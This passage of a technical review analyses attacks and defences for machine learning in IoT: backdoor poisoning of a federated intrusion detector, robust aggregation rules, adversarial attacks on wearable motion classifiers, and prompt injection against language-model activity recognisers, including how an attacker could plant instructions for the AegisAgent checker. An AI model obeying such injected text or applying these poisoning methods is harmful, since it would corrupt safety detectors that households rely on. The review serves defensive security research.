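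DÏoT's model works like a program that predicts the next word in a sentence. The gateway turns each packet into a symbol based on seven properties, such as direction, length and the time since the previous packet. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, estimates the probability of each symbol given the 20 before it. The gateway treats a packet as anomalous if its probability is below 1%, and raises an alarm when more than half of 250 consecutive packets are anomalous.

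To test this, Nguyen and colleagues infected five devices with the Mirai malware and also recorded 14 devices in real homes for a week. DÏoT detected 95.6% of the attacks, in 257 milliseconds on average, and raised no false alarms on the household traffic. They chose the alarm thresholds using the same attack recordings, so the detection rate may be lower for other malware. Infected devices that were only waiting for commands sent about one packet every 20 seconds, and DÏoT detected these in a third of cases.

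Federated training lowered the attack detection rate only slightly, from 95.60% for a model trained centrally on all the data to 94.07% for one trained across 15 gateways. It also saved time. The model for one brand of smart plug needed just under 25 hours of traffic to stop raising false alarms, and ten gateways could collect that much in about two and a half hours.

DÏoT assumes that new devices are free of malware while the system learns their behaviour and that nobody has compromised the gateway. Nguyen and colleagues recognised that retraining creates an opportunity for poisoning and suggested that gateways filter out suspicious samples before training on them.

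### Planting a backdoor through the devices

Two years later, a team that included three of DÏoT's designers exploited this weakness. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020) showed that an attacker can poison the shared model without compromising any gateway.

The attacker controls some ordinary devices and has them mix a little malware traffic into their normal traffic. As long as the mixture raises no alarm, the gateway treats it as normal and trains on it. The gateway then sends its update to the service. After a few rounds, the shared model has a backdoor triggered by the malware's pattern of packets, so it accepts the malware's traffic in every household.

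An attacker who mixes malicious traffic into benign traffic has to keep the mixture below DÏoT's alarm threshold. In a test with five types of device, malicious traffic could reach about 37% of the volume of benign traffic before DÏoT detected it. This is possible because DÏoT raises an alarm only when more than half the packets in a window are anomalous.

In the main experiment, the researchers simulated 100 gateways, each with about 3,000 packets from a weather station. When 20 of the gateways had a compromised station and malicious traffic was at 35%, the poisoned model accepted all the malicious samples as normal, while still accepting all the genuine normal traffic. The attack became unreliable only when 5% or fewer of the gateways had a compromised device.

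Two existing kinds of defence failed against this backdoor attack. One sorts the updates into two clusters and discards the smaller. With 25 poisoned gateways, clustering worked when malicious traffic was at 30%, but at 20% the poisoned updates resembled the honest ones closely enough to pass, and the backdoor was fully effective after three rounds. The other defence limits the size of each update and adds random noise to the average. The backdoor still worked even with the strongest noise, which also caused the detector to reject 5.8% of normal traffic.

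### Combining rules that limit outliers

An attacker who controls a gateway has more freedom than one who controls a weather station. Researchers call a participant that may send arbitrary updates a Byzantine client. One such client can control the result of plain averaging. Suppose four honest gateways want to change a parameter by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and a malicious one sends 10. The mean is 2.84, more than twice the largest honest value. To get a mean of −1, the attacker could send −9.2 instead.

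*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) describes three rules that servers can use in place of the mean. The coordinate-wise median sorts the clients' values for each parameter and takes the middle one. In this example the median is 1.1, and it would still be 1.1 if the attacker sent a million. This rule assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

The trimmed mean also treats each parameter separately. The server removes the k largest and k smallest values and averages the rest. With k = 1, it drops 0.9 and 10 and gets 1.1. The method works only if k is at least the number of malicious clients, which again must be less than half of all clients.

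Krum compares whole updates. If there are n clients and at most f of them are malicious, the server gives client i the score

Sᵢ = Σ ‖gⱼ − gᵢ‖²

where gᵢ is the client's update and the sum covers the n − f − 2 updates closest to it. The server then uses the update with the lowest score and ignores all the others. In the example, n is 5 and f is 1, so each score covers the two nearest neighbours. The updates 1.0 and 1.1 tie at 0.02, 0.9 and 1.2 score 0.05, and the attacker's 10 scores about 157. Krum therefore assumes that the server knows an upper limit on the number of attackers and that honest updates lie close together. It also wastes most of what the gateways learned, since only one update survives each round.

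### When the outlier is honest

Households own different devices and use them differently, so the distribution of data varies from one device to another. Such data are called non-IID, short for "not independent and identically distributed", and they cause honest updates to differ as well.

Suppose the honest gateways send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 4.0, where the 4.0 comes from a home with unusual devices, and the attacker sends 4.5. The median is again 1.1, so the server ignores both the attacker and the unusual home. Removing the attacker would not help that home, because the median of the four honest values is 1.05. Krum also chooses a value from the majority, 1.0. If the model is an intrusion detector, it may then flag the unusual home's ordinary traffic as an attack.

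The trimmed mean includes the 4.0 and comes to 2.03 only because the attacker sent something larger. If the attacker sends 1.0 instead, the server trims the 4.0, and the result falls to 1.03. By choosing its value, the attacker can move the trimmed mean anywhere between 1.0 and 2.03. In the earlier example, with four similar homes, the range was only 1.0 to 1.1. One unusual but honest gateway has therefore made the attacker's range ten times as wide, and the attacker can exploit this across the many thousands of parameters in a real model.

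Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FL-OA*, point out another problem with comparing whole updates. As the number of parameters grows, the largest and smallest distances between pairs of updates become relatively similar, so distance becomes less reliable for identifying malicious updates.

### FLTrust and FLAME

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum compare clients only with one another. Cao and colleagues argue that these methods fail for this reason, since the server has no client it can trust. In FLTrust, the server itself collects a small, clean set of examples, called the root dataset. In each round, it trains the current model on these examples, as a client would, to obtain its own update g₀.

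The server then gives every client a trust score, which is the cosine of the angle between the client's update and g₀, or zero if the cosine is negative. An update that points the same way as the server's scores 1, one at an angle of 60 degrees scores 0.5, and one at 90 degrees or more has no influence. Next, the server rescales every update to the length of its own, so that an attacker gains nothing by sending huge values. Finally, it averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score:

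g = Σ TSᵢ · (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ / Σ TSᵢ

FLTrust assumes that the root dataset is clean and reasonably similar to the clients' data, but it does not need most clients to be honest. Cao and colleagues tested it on five image datasets and one of smartphone motion data, including with adaptive attacks optimised against FLTrust. With fewer than 100 root examples and 40% to 60% malicious clients, its models were as accurate as those from plain averaging without an attack. On one version of a handwritten-digit dataset, the error rate was 4% with 60% malicious clients. An attack designed for Krum raised Krum's error rate on the same data from 10% to 90%.

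Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), a larger team that included everyone behind the attack on DÏoT, took a different approach in *FLAME*. They observed that a poisoned model can differ noticeably from honest ones in direction, in size, or in neither, and FLAME has a step for each case.

1. The server measures the angles between all pairs of models and groups the models into clusters. It keeps the cluster that contains a majority of the clients and discards the rest. The algorithm determines the number of clusters itself, because an attacker facing a fixed number could plant that many different backdoors and be sure of getting one of them in with the honest models.
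2. The server measures how far each model has moved from the previous shared model. It shrinks any change larger than the median to the median size.
3. The server averages the remaining models and adds random noise, which is meant to erase whatever is left of a backdoor. The filtering and shrinking allow it to use much less noise than this would otherwise take.

FLAME assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. Nguyen and colleagues report that it removed backdoors with a negligible loss of accuracy in tests on image classification, word prediction and IoT intrusion detection. Their claim that it is independent of how the data are distributed seems too strong. The server doesn't need to know the distribution, but it still discards clients outside the majority cluster, which may include an honest home with unusual devices.

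### A comparison on industrial traffic

*Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems* (Singh, Roy and So, 2025) compares these rules with its own system, ZTA-FL, on Edge-IIoTset, a dataset of industrial IoT traffic with 14 types of attack. Each of the 100 simulated devices received only three classes of traffic and between 500 and 5,000 samples. The results are averages over five runs in which 30% of the devices were malicious and flipped labels, distorted their updates or planted a backdoor.

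| Method | Accuracy with flipped labels | Accuracy with distorted updates | Backdoor success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 67.8% | 71.3% | 87.3% |
| Krum | 82.4% | 83.9% | 45.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 85.1% | 84.6% | 38.7% |
| FLTrust | 89.4% | 88.2% | 15.3% |
| FLAME | 90.1% | 89.7% | 12.8% |
| ZTA-FL | 93.2% | 91.7% | 8.7% |

The order of the methods is plausible, since the older rules rely most heavily on honest updates being alike, but there are two reasons for caution. Elsewhere, Singh and colleagues give the same backdoor figures for FedAvg and ZTA-FL with 20% malicious devices, so the last column may describe a milder attack than the other two. FLAME and FLTrust also beat FedAvg by about two points when there was no attack. That is odd, because FLAME adds noise and may discard honest updates, and it suggests that the researchers may not have tuned FedAvg well.

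ZTA-FL judges an update by which traffic features it relies on. The server measures this on a shared validation dataset using SHAP, a technique that attributes a model's output to its inputs. The server rejects updates whose pattern of important features deviates too much from a reference. ZTA-FL therefore depends on trusted data, as FLTrust does.

Singh and colleagues tested ZTA-FL against an adaptive attacker, who poisons the model while keeping the pattern of important features stable. This attacker reduced accuracy by 12.3%. From ZTA-FL's 97.8% on clean data, that would leave about 86%, which is worse than FLAME's score in the table. The study didn't test FLAME against an attack tailored to it, so the table doesn't show which defense would better resist an attacker who knows how it works. ZTA-FL's accuracy also fell to 78.4% when 40% of the devices colluded. Attackers who made only tiny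 changes in each round went unnoticed for more than 50 rounds and reduced accuracy by 7.3%.

### What attestation can prove

ZTA-FL also requires each device to identify itself through attestation before every round. A security chip in the device, called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), signs a measurement of the running software. The server checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved versions. This stops an attacker from inventing thousands of fake devices or running modified training software.

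Attestation does not show that the training data have not been poisoned. In the attack on DÏoT, every gateway ran the correct software and would have passed attestation. In the results for ZTA-FL, adding attestation alone to plain averaging raised accuracy under poisoning from 67.8% to 68.1%, while adding the SHAP-based rule alone raised it to 91.4%.

Attestation took only 0.4 seconds of a 28.2-second round, although Singh and colleagues emulated the chip in software and expect real hardware to be somewhat slower. Rounds took 97% longer with the full system than with plain averaging, mainly because of adversarial training and the SHAP calculations. The researchers acknowledge that this overhead may be too high for many battery-powered sensors.

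The penalties for failing the checks could be a bigger problem for honest but unusual devices. Every device has a trust score of at most 1. The server halves this score whenever it rejects an update and quarantines any device below 0.6, so a single rejection quarantines a device, however good its record. When each device saw only one class of traffic, the server wrongly rejected 8.2% of honest updates. If those rejections were random, more than half of the honest devices would be quarantined within ten rounds.

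### Attackers who do not need to coordinate

Many attacks on robust rules require the malicious clients to share information, so that their updates resemble one another and pass as normal. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, consider this unrealistic. Successful attacks typically require about 20% of the clients, which in a system of one million means 200,000 compromised devices in regular contact. Firewalls might detect their communication.

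In the XFED attack, malware on each device computes an honest update, then shifts it in a direction fixed in advance. The size of the shift depends only on the shared models the server has sent to that device. The attack requires no information about the server's rule for combining updates or about other clients' data. On six datasets, XFED got past five robust combining rules and three other defences, and it did more damage than six earlier attacks. It is designed to make the model worse in general, so these results provide little evidence about backdoors.

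*SecureDyn-FL* (Soomro, Ur Rehman and colleagues, 2026) tracks each client's updates over time and uses a statistical model to pick out those that don't fit. The system was tested on N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from infected IoT devices, with both uniform and non-IID data and with up to 50% malicious clients. Its best accuracy was 99.01%. According to the abstract, the system protects against adaptive poisoning, but the threat model excludes sophisticated adaptive attacks and collusion between clients, so the result applies only to conventional attacks. XFED shows that attackers can defeat many defences even without colluding.

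### Voting instead of averaging

A server can also avoid averaging parameters. In *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026), three clients each trained a random forest of 100 decision trees on CICIDS2017, the enterprise traffic dataset used in the A2PM tests. The server combined all 300 trees into one forest and let them vote. The data were non-IID, since each type of attack went mainly to one client, which received 60% of it. One client then flipped a share of its training labels.

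| Labels flipped | Accuracy of the joint forest | Accuracy of the malicious client's forest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.94% | 99.82% |
| 40% | 99.94% | 97.65% |
| 60% | 99.96% | 84.33% |

The joint forest held up because the 200 honest trees outvoted the other 100. The malicious trees could still win the vote on a type of attack that is common in one honest client's training data but rare in the other's, because they would need only 51 honest trees to make the same error. Overall accuracy might barely drop even then.

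Muallem and colleagues suggest that the server could identify the attacker by testing each client's forest separately, since the malicious client's forest performs noticeably worse. This would catch only crude attacks. The poisoned model in the DÏoT experiment performed perfectly on normal traffic, so a test without the right malware samples would not have detected the poisoning.

The 84.33% figure is also hard to explain. Flipping a random 60% of the labels is the same as flipping all of them and then flipping a random 40% back. The forest learned the true labels almost perfectly when 40% were wrong, so with 60% wrong it should have learned the reversed labels equally well and scored about 2%. The researchers ran the experiment once and used no adaptive attacker, so the study is best read as a demonstration of how voting works.

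### Making room for unusual gateways

One proposed way to protect a model without excluding honest clients whose data are different is to judge updates against trusted reference data, as FLTrust does. Mouri and colleagues accept that this helps against poisoning but object that it breaks a basic principle of federated learning, that the server holds no client data. The objection is weaker for IoT devices than for medical records or private messages, because an operator can buy the devices and record their traffic in a laboratory, as DÏoT's designers did with 33 devices. But laboratory traffic may not resemble traffic in people's homes, and a device that the operator never bought will be as much of an outlier as before.

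In FL-OA, a separate organisation, the auditor, holds the reference data. The server forwards the clients' updates to the auditor, which scores them by comparing only the most important parameters. Clients also apply a correction during training that pulls them towards a common direction, to keep honest updates from drifting apart. Zhang and colleagues report that FL-OA outperformed existing defences at several levels of non-IID data. However, FL-OA requires a second gradient calculation in every training step, which roughly doubles the work for the device. Clients must also trust the auditor with their updates, from which an attacker may be able to infer private data. Zhang and colleagues assume that the law and concern for its reputation will keep the auditor honest.

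In personalised federated learning, part of each client's model is trained only on that client's data. In SecureDyn-FL, the clients share the layers that extract features from the traffic, while each keeps its own final classifier. A home with unusual devices can then classify its traffic differently from most other homes. However, if one of its devices was infected during training, the local classifier learns from the poisoned traffic, and no other household's data corrects the mistake.

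The server can also group similar clients and train a model for each group. DÏoT keeps a separate model for every type of device, which removes much of the variation between honest updates. The separate models also raised no false alarms in the 14-device test, whereas a single model for all device types would have raised about eight a day.

Smaller groups are easier to take over, though. Suppose 1,000 gateways participate but only 25 have a particular kettle. An attacker would need 501 gateways for a majority in a common model but only 13 in the kettle's model. A backdoor may take only five infected kettles, if the 20% that sufficed for the weather station is also enough here.

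## Motion data and activity recognition on wearables

Households own different devices, people move differently, and a sensor on the wrist records the same walk differently from one on the ankle. Software that recognises activities from motion data has to handle these differences, and so does an attacker who develops an attack on their own device to use against someone else's.

### From readings to activities

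Phones, watches and fitness bands usually contain an accelerometer, which measures acceleration along three axes, and often a gyroscope, which measures how fast the device rotates around those axes. An accelerometer also registers gravity, so its readings indicate the device's tilt even when it is still, which helps distinguish lying from standing.

It is hard to tell from a single reading what somebody is doing, so the software cuts the stream into windows and classifies each window. A common window size is 128 readings at 50 per second, or 2.56 seconds. If neighbouring windows overlap by half, the software produces a new label every 1.28 seconds.

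Some classifiers use statistical features of each window, such as the mean and variance along each axis. A convolutional neural network can instead take the window's raw readings (384 numbers for a three-axis accelerometer) and learn its own features by sliding small filters along the series. Both output a label such as "walking" or "sitting".

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce the label the attacker chose. An untargeted attack is enough to corrupt a step count, but an attacker who wants a fall classified as sitting needs a targeted one.

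### An attack on one model, tried on five others

Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, studied adversarial transfer using accelerometer readings from three public datasets. For UCI, 30 people performed six activities in a laboratory with a smartphone at the waist. For MHEALTH, ten people performed twelve activities with sensors on the chest, right wrist and left ankle. For Daily Log, seven people went about their normal days with a phone and a smartwatch and chose where to carry them.

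Sah and Ghasemzadeh tested whether adversarial examples transfer between models. They trained six types of model on 45 statistical features per window. One type, k-nearest neighbours (k-NN), assigns a window the most common label among the most similar training windows. They computed adversarial examples using only the neural network, then tested them on all six models. The table gives the success rates for the basic iterative method, which repeats small FGSM steps much as PGD does. The targeted attacks tried to make the models predict "sitting".

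| Model | UCI, untargeted | UCI, targeted | MHEALTH, untargeted | MHEALTH, targeted | Daily Log, untargeted | Daily Log, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (source) | 99.81% | 99.32% | 97.04% | 98.50% | 89.41% | 92.29% |
| Support vector classifier | 84.78% | 35.00% | 80.45% | 31.46% | 52.11% | 0.09% |
| Logistic regression | 84.12% | 40.02% | 81.17% | 72.25% | 54.93% | 4.32% |
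| k-NN | 86.33% | 27.56% | 79.73% | 26.48% | 51.67% | 4.03% |
| Random forest | 89.79% | 41.59% | 85.58% | 5.18% | 55.29% | 4.41% |
| Decision tree | 85.98% | 25.01% | 84.62% | 18.94% | 79.92% | 6.11% |

Untargeted attacks transferred well on UCI and MHEALTH but much less well on Daily Log, where targeted attacks almost always failed. Sah and Ghasemzadeh suspect that unfiltered noise in the everyday recordings led each model to learn something different. They also recommend training on large real-world datasets, since Daily Log is the largest of the three. But it also differs from the other two in filtering, participants and device position, so the comparison doesn't show that size helps.

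The attacker in this test could make large changes. The features ran from −1 to 1 and the perturbation budget was 0.5, so the attacker could move every feature by up to a quarter of its full range in either direction. The attacker also changed the computed features rather than the readings behind them, so an altered window, like some altered traffic records, may be impossible. For example, its mean could be higher than its highest reading.

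The attack that most reliably fools the source model may be the least likely to transfer to other models. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error, fooled the UCI neural network every time but the support vector classifier only 7.57% of the time. A change that barely crosses one model's decision boundary often doesn't cross another's. On Daily Log, single-step FGSM transferred better than the iterative method to all five other models.

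The 7.57% is also odd because the support vector classifier misclassified about 24% of the unaltered UCI test windows, and under Sah and Ghasemzadeh's definition those errors should count as successes for the attacker. The scores therefore probably exclude windows that the target model already misclassified.

Sah and Ghasemzadeh recommend decision trees and k-NN as the more robust models, but their results support this only for some targeted attacks. On UCI, untargeted attacks fooled both models about as often as they fooled the others. They also attacked a decision tree directly, with a method meant to find the nearest input that the tree gets wrong. This attack succeeded for about 40% of the UCI windows, whereas adversarial examples made for the neural network fooled the tree in 86% of cases. If both attacks measured the perturbation budget in the same way, the direct attack should have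 succeeded at least as often, so the 40% may reflect a faulty search rather than a robust tree.

### Other people, body positions and datasets

For the remaining tests, Sah and Ghasemzadeh trained pairs of identical convolutional networks on raw readings and used budgets from 0.1 to 0.9. These budgets allow large changes. If a sensor's readings ran from −2 g to 2 g, where 1 g is the pull of gravity, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 could raise or lower every reading by 1 g.

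The test of transfer between people used one network trained on half of the participants and another trained on the rest. Untargeted attacks transferred well on UCI and MHEALTH and less well on Daily Log, while targeted attacks failed on all three. The source network's accuracy on the other group's unaltered windows followed a similar pattern: 61% on UCI and 67% on MHEALTH, but only 25% on Daily Log.

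Transfer between body positions varied more. The second column of the table gives the share of unaltered windows from the source position that the target model classified correctly.

| Source and target | Accuracy without an attack | Highest untargeted success | Highest targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest to ankle | 19% | 40% | almost 0% |
| Wrist to chest | 24% | above 90% | 80% |
| Ankle to wrist | 20% | 98% | 0% |

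Untargeted attacks from chest to ankle succeeded 0 to 40% of the time, depending on the attack and the budget. Sah and Ghasemzadeh attribute the differences to distance, because the wrist and chest are close together. That explanation fits the targeted attacks but not the 98% success rate from ankle to wrist. Three pairs of body positions from a single dataset, each tested in one direction, are too few to establish a rule.

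It is also unclear what these figures mean for a real attack. The test appears to feed altered chest windows to an ankle model that already misclassifies 81% of unaltered ones. An attacker who could replace the ankle's readings with chest readings would hardly need an adversarial example. A more realistic attacker would use the chest model to compute a change, then add it to the ankle's own readings. The 80% targeted success from wrist to chest has a similar problem, because the chest model may label many wrist windows "sitting" without any attack.

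How well attacks transferred between datasets depended heavily on the budget. From UCI to MHEALTH, untargeted attacks succeeded in at most 0.19% of cases with a budget of 0.1 and 40.23% with a budget of 0.9, and targeted attacks never succeeded. From Daily Log to UCI, the highest untargeted success rates at the same two budgets were about 25% and 82.52%, but targeted success stayed below 12%.

### Why these differences are a weak defence

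Gravity acts along different sensor axes depending on how a person wears the device. A sensor on the ankle records a jolt at every step, while one on the chest records gentler motion, and each person has their own gait. Models trained on such different signals learn to rely on different features, so a change that misleads one model may have little effect on another. Targeted attacks transfer least well because they have to move the window of sensor data towards the target model's representation of one particular activity.

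Suppose a chest model scores a window for "walking" as 3a + 2b − c, and an ankle model scores it as 2a − b − 2c, where a, b and c are features of the window. An attacker who knows only the chest model lowers a and b by ε and raises c by ε. This reduces the chest score by 6ε but the ankle score by only 3ε, because lowering b raises the ankle score. An attacker who knows the ankle model raises b instead, which reduces the ankle score by 5ε, so they can achieve the same 3ε reduction with changes 60% as large.

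Variation between people and positions protects a device only while the attacker has to guess at its model. In the chest-to-ankle test, attacks on the chest model itself reached 100%. An attacker who buys a unit but cannot extract its model can wear the unit in the same place and train a close copy. Sah and Ghasemzadeh's advice to train on private data makes copying harder but doesn't make the model more robust. Attacks can also transfer between detectors of sensor faults, so the same caution applies to them.

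### Changes generated for each window

An attacker may also learn from the target's replies. In Chathoth and Lee (2025), *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data*, the attacker can send windows to a cloud service and observe its predictions. They use these to train a generator, a small neural network that takes a window and produces a change δ tailored to it. Training minimises

L = L_B + λ‖δ‖²

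where L_B is large when the service fails to return the attacker's chosen label, and λ sets how strongly the training penalises large changes. The attacker then intercepts each new window and adds the generated change before the window reaches the service.

This is an evasion attack in the terms used so far, because the attacker alters neither the model nor its training data. Chathoth and Lee call it a backdoor attack and the change a trigger.

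The tests used UCI, MotionSense, which contains phone recordings of 24 people, and a gait dataset. The gait model predicts whether two recordings come from the same person, so a service could use it to authenticate customers. The comparison uses random noise between -1 and 1, which changes readings by 0.5 on average.

| Dataset | Success of generated changes | Average size of generated changes | Success of random noise |
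|---|---|---|---|
| Gait | 91% | 0.22 | 7% |
| MotionSense | 98% | 0.08 | 20% |
| UCI | 97% | 0.09 | 67% |

These results came from a generator trained on 70% of the classifier's own training data. When Chathoth and Lee trained it on separate recordings instead, the attack still succeeded at least 95% of the time on the two activity datasets, but it made much larger changes to the data. On MotionSense, the average change rose from 0.08 to between 0.53 and 0.77, depending on how much data the generator had. This exceeds the random noise in the comparison, so the attack is much less subtle without the original data. On the gait dataset, success fell to between 54% and 81%.

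The attacker may also have had more access than Chathoth and Lee describe. They train the generator by backpropagation, which requires the gradient of the classifier's output. A service that returns only labels does not supply a gradient, and they do not explain how the attacker obtains one.

They tried three defences. Activation clustering groups samples with the same predicted label by the classifier's internal activations, which should separate samples with a trigger from the rest. On UCI, it did not separate altered samples from clean ones. Pruning sets some of the model's weights to zero, which may remove a planted behaviour. After pruning, the attack still succeeded 98% of the time, while accuracy on clean data fell from 94.3% to 93.9% or 92.9%, depending on the method. But these defences are meant to detect or remove something planted in a model, and nobody had planted anything here,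 so their failure is not evidence that they would miss a real backdoor.

Adversarial training was a more suitable choice. After retraining, the gait classifier correctly classified 94.12% of the samples from the old generator. Chathoth and Lee then trained a new generator against the retrained classifier, and this adaptive attack succeeded in 87% of cases, compared with 91% before the defence. Full adversarial training might have resisted the new attack better than this single round of retraining.

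Message authentication does not help against somebody who controls the phone itself, and with a gait login, that person may be the impostor.

### Altering the movement itself

Both studies altered stored recordings. An attacker who wants to alter what a sensor measures on a moving body would face further obstacles. They may not know when a window begins, so a change computed for one alignment may not line up with the actual window. If windows overlap by half, most readings belong to two windows, and the change has to work in both. The attacker must also produce the right acceleration along three axes, up to 50 times a second, while the wearer's movements keep changing.

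Simpler manipulations may be more practical. *AegisAgent* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on sensor spoofing as evidence that attackers can add noise or slow drift to motion readings, or replay a recorded segment. Its own experiments again use public recordings, so they do not show how well these manipulations would work on a real sensor worn by a moving person.

### Finding and repairing false labels

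Activity recognisers are also vulnerable to label flipping. Swapping the labels of similar activities, such as sitting and standing, is harder to notice than swapping labels at random.

Mithsara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems*, used large language models to find and repair such labels. They gave the model a window of readings with its reported label and asked it to act as an expert, reason step by step about whether the two match, and suggest another label if they do not. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini on three public datasets, MotionSense, HHAR and WISDM. The table shows the range across these datasets when the prompt contained no examples.

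| Model | False labels detected | Detected labels repaired correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 83% to 97% | 13% to 28% |
| GPT-4 | 97% to 100% | 83% to 97% |
| Gemini | 90% to 97% | 16% to 32% |

With three examples of each activity in the prompt, all three models detected and repaired every false label.

The detection rates mean little, however, because Mithsara and colleagues showed the models only windows with false labels, so a model that called every label false would have scored 100%. GPT-3.5 and Gemini may have done nearly this when they had no examples. They corrected about 20% of the labels, which is the rate expected from guessing at random among the five activities that remain after the false label is ruled out.

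In practice most labels would be correct, so false alarms would matter a great deal. If 50 of 1,000 windows had false labels, a model that repaired all 50 but wrongly changed 10% of the other labels would leave 95 errors, nearly twice as many as before. The repair rates are more informative, but each dataset provided only 30 test cases, one for every way to replace one of six activities with another. A model that is wrong 5% of the time would still get all 30 right in about one test out of five. The summary gives GPT-4 a perfect score, but the detailed results for prompts with one example show that it wrongly relabelled a stair-climbing window as walking.

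Mithsara and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 outperformed traditional methods on all datasets, but k-NN matched its perfect repair score on MotionSense and HHAR. k-NN did clearly worse only on WISDM, where it scored 63%. However, it needed 40,915 training samples per activity, and a defender whose labels are under attack may not have that many trustworthy ones. The main argument for GPT-4 is that it used three examples per activity, which are far easier to check by hand.

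GPT-4 took 21 to 25 seconds to check a two-second MotionSense window, while k-NN took about a hundredth of a second. At that rate, GPT-4 would need more than ten hours to check an hour of recordings one window at a time. Using GPT-4 would also send the wearer's motion data to an outside company. Models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may well be better at reading sensor data, but only a test with correct labels could show whether they are safe to use for repairs.

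### Instructions hidden in the input

Some recent activity recognisers use a language model as the classifier. Software converts the sensor readings into text, adds an instruction and perhaps some context, and asks the model to identify the activity. An attacker who can insert text into this prompt can try to change the model's task. This attack, called prompt injection, also threatens home assistants built on language models.

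Wang and colleagues distinguish attacks on the sensor readings, on the text that describes them, and on the complete prompt. They define prompt injection broadly, so their 15 attacks include adding sensor noise and substituting synonyms as well as inserting new instructions. They rated the harm of the resulting errors from 1 to 5. The average was 2.7 for changes to the description alone, 3.55 for changes to the readings, and 3.97 for the hybrid group, which includes attacks that combine several methods.

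A preliminary test targeted IMUGPT-2.0, which generates artificial motion data from text to train ordinary classifiers. Even misspelling "sitting" as "siting" could make it produce the wrong movement. Altered text therefore poisons the classifiers' training data. The attacks lowered accuracy on three datasets from 85–92% to 45–53%, and standard text defences recovered only about five percentage points.

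Wang and colleagues built AegisAgent to detect and repair such inputs. It first smooths out extreme sensor values and removes suspicious words, then checks whether the readings, the description and the context agree. For example, if a description mentions sitting still but the readings show strong, regular acceleration, the check should raise an alert. In doubtful cases, AegisAgent runs several lines of reasoning with a language model, combines their scores, and starts again if one of them produces an objection. A planning component chooses the steps using a memory of earlier cases.

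In tests on five recognisers, each combined with four language models that assigned the final labels, AegisAgent detected 85% of attacks on average and cut the share that succeeded from about 61% to 32%. Wang and colleagues describe this as a 30% reduction, which is correct in percentage points, but the relative reduction is almost half. With any given language model, the undefended success rate is identical for all five recognisers, so the researchers may not have measured it separately for each one.

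The comparison with other defences is less convincing. Wang and colleagues report an average detection rate of 93% and a remaining attack success rate of 27.2% for AegisAgent, but these figures match its best single combination, not the average over all 20. Attacks succeeded 74.3% and 66.1% of the time against two of the competing defences, compared with 61% without any defence. Either these defences made the recognisers more vulnerable or the researchers tested them under different conditions.

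AegisAgent's reported added delay of 78.6 milliseconds probably leaves out most of the text generation. The system uses a language model with nine billion parameters, and the researchers measured the delay on a workstation with three powerful graphics cards. At 16-bit precision, a model of this size has to read about 18 gigabytes of memory for every word fragment it generates, which takes one of these cards roughly 20 milliseconds. Generating several lines of reasoning would therefore take far longer than the reported total.

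None of the 15 attacks was designed to get past AegisAgent. An attacker who knew about the consistency check could alter the readings and the description together so that they agree. They could also put instructions to AegisAgent in the text, since its language model has to read the text it is checking. A conventional classifier that accepts only numbers can still misclassify altered readings, but it has no instructions for an attacker to override. That may be reason enough to leave the language model out of a fall detector with a short, fixed list of activities.

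## Radio signals and classifiers in low-power receivers

Anyone within range of a radio receiver can add to its input by transmitting, whereas altering a wristband's readings requires access to the wristband or its data. The attacker's control over a learned model depends on what happens to the added signal before it reaches the model.

### From a radio wave to a label

A transmitter encodes data by varying the strength (amplitude) and timing (phase) of a wave. The receiver compares the incoming wave with two reference waves a quarter of a cycle apart and records one number for each, the in-phase component I and the quadrature component Q. If you plot the pair as a point, its distance from the centre is the amplitude and its angle is the phase.

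Modulation is the rule that turns bits into such points. Binary phase-shift keying (BPSK) uses two opposite phases, so each symbol carries one bit. QPSK uses four phases to carry two bits per symbol, and QAM16 uses sixteen combinations of amplitude and phase to carry four.

A receiver that monitors other people's transmissions has to recognise their modulation, whereas a thermostat and its gateway agree on theirs beforehand. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, list several uses for this monitoring, including detecting anomalies and managing crowded frequencies. They also describe a military use, in which one side wants to read the other's messages. Here the "attacker" is a transmitter disguising its own signal, and the "defender" is an eavesdropper. Similar classifiers identify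 individual devices by their signals. *Adversarial Attack and Defense for LoRa Device Identification and Authentication* (2024) deals with this task for LoRa, a long-range radio technology for battery-powered sensors.

### Noise as the yardstick

Every receiver also records noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) proposed a similar measure for attacks, the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR), which is the power of the attacker's signal (the perturbation) divided by the power of the noise. They consider a perturbation practically imperceptible if it is no stronger than the noise.

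Engineers state both ratios in decibels (dB), where 10 dB means ten times the power, 0 dB means equal power and −10 dB means a tenth. At an SNR of 10 dB and a PNR of −10 dB, the perturbation has 1% of the signal's power and a tenth of its amplitude. Zhang and colleagues convert the PNR into a perturbation budget with

ε = √( PNR · ‖x‖² / (SNR + 1) )

where x is the recorded window and both ratios are plain numbers, not decibels. The 1 is there because the recording contains noise as well as signal. In the example, ε is about 9.5% of the window's length ‖x‖. This is an L2 budget, so it limits the total energy of the change, and the attacker may concentrate that energy on a few samples.

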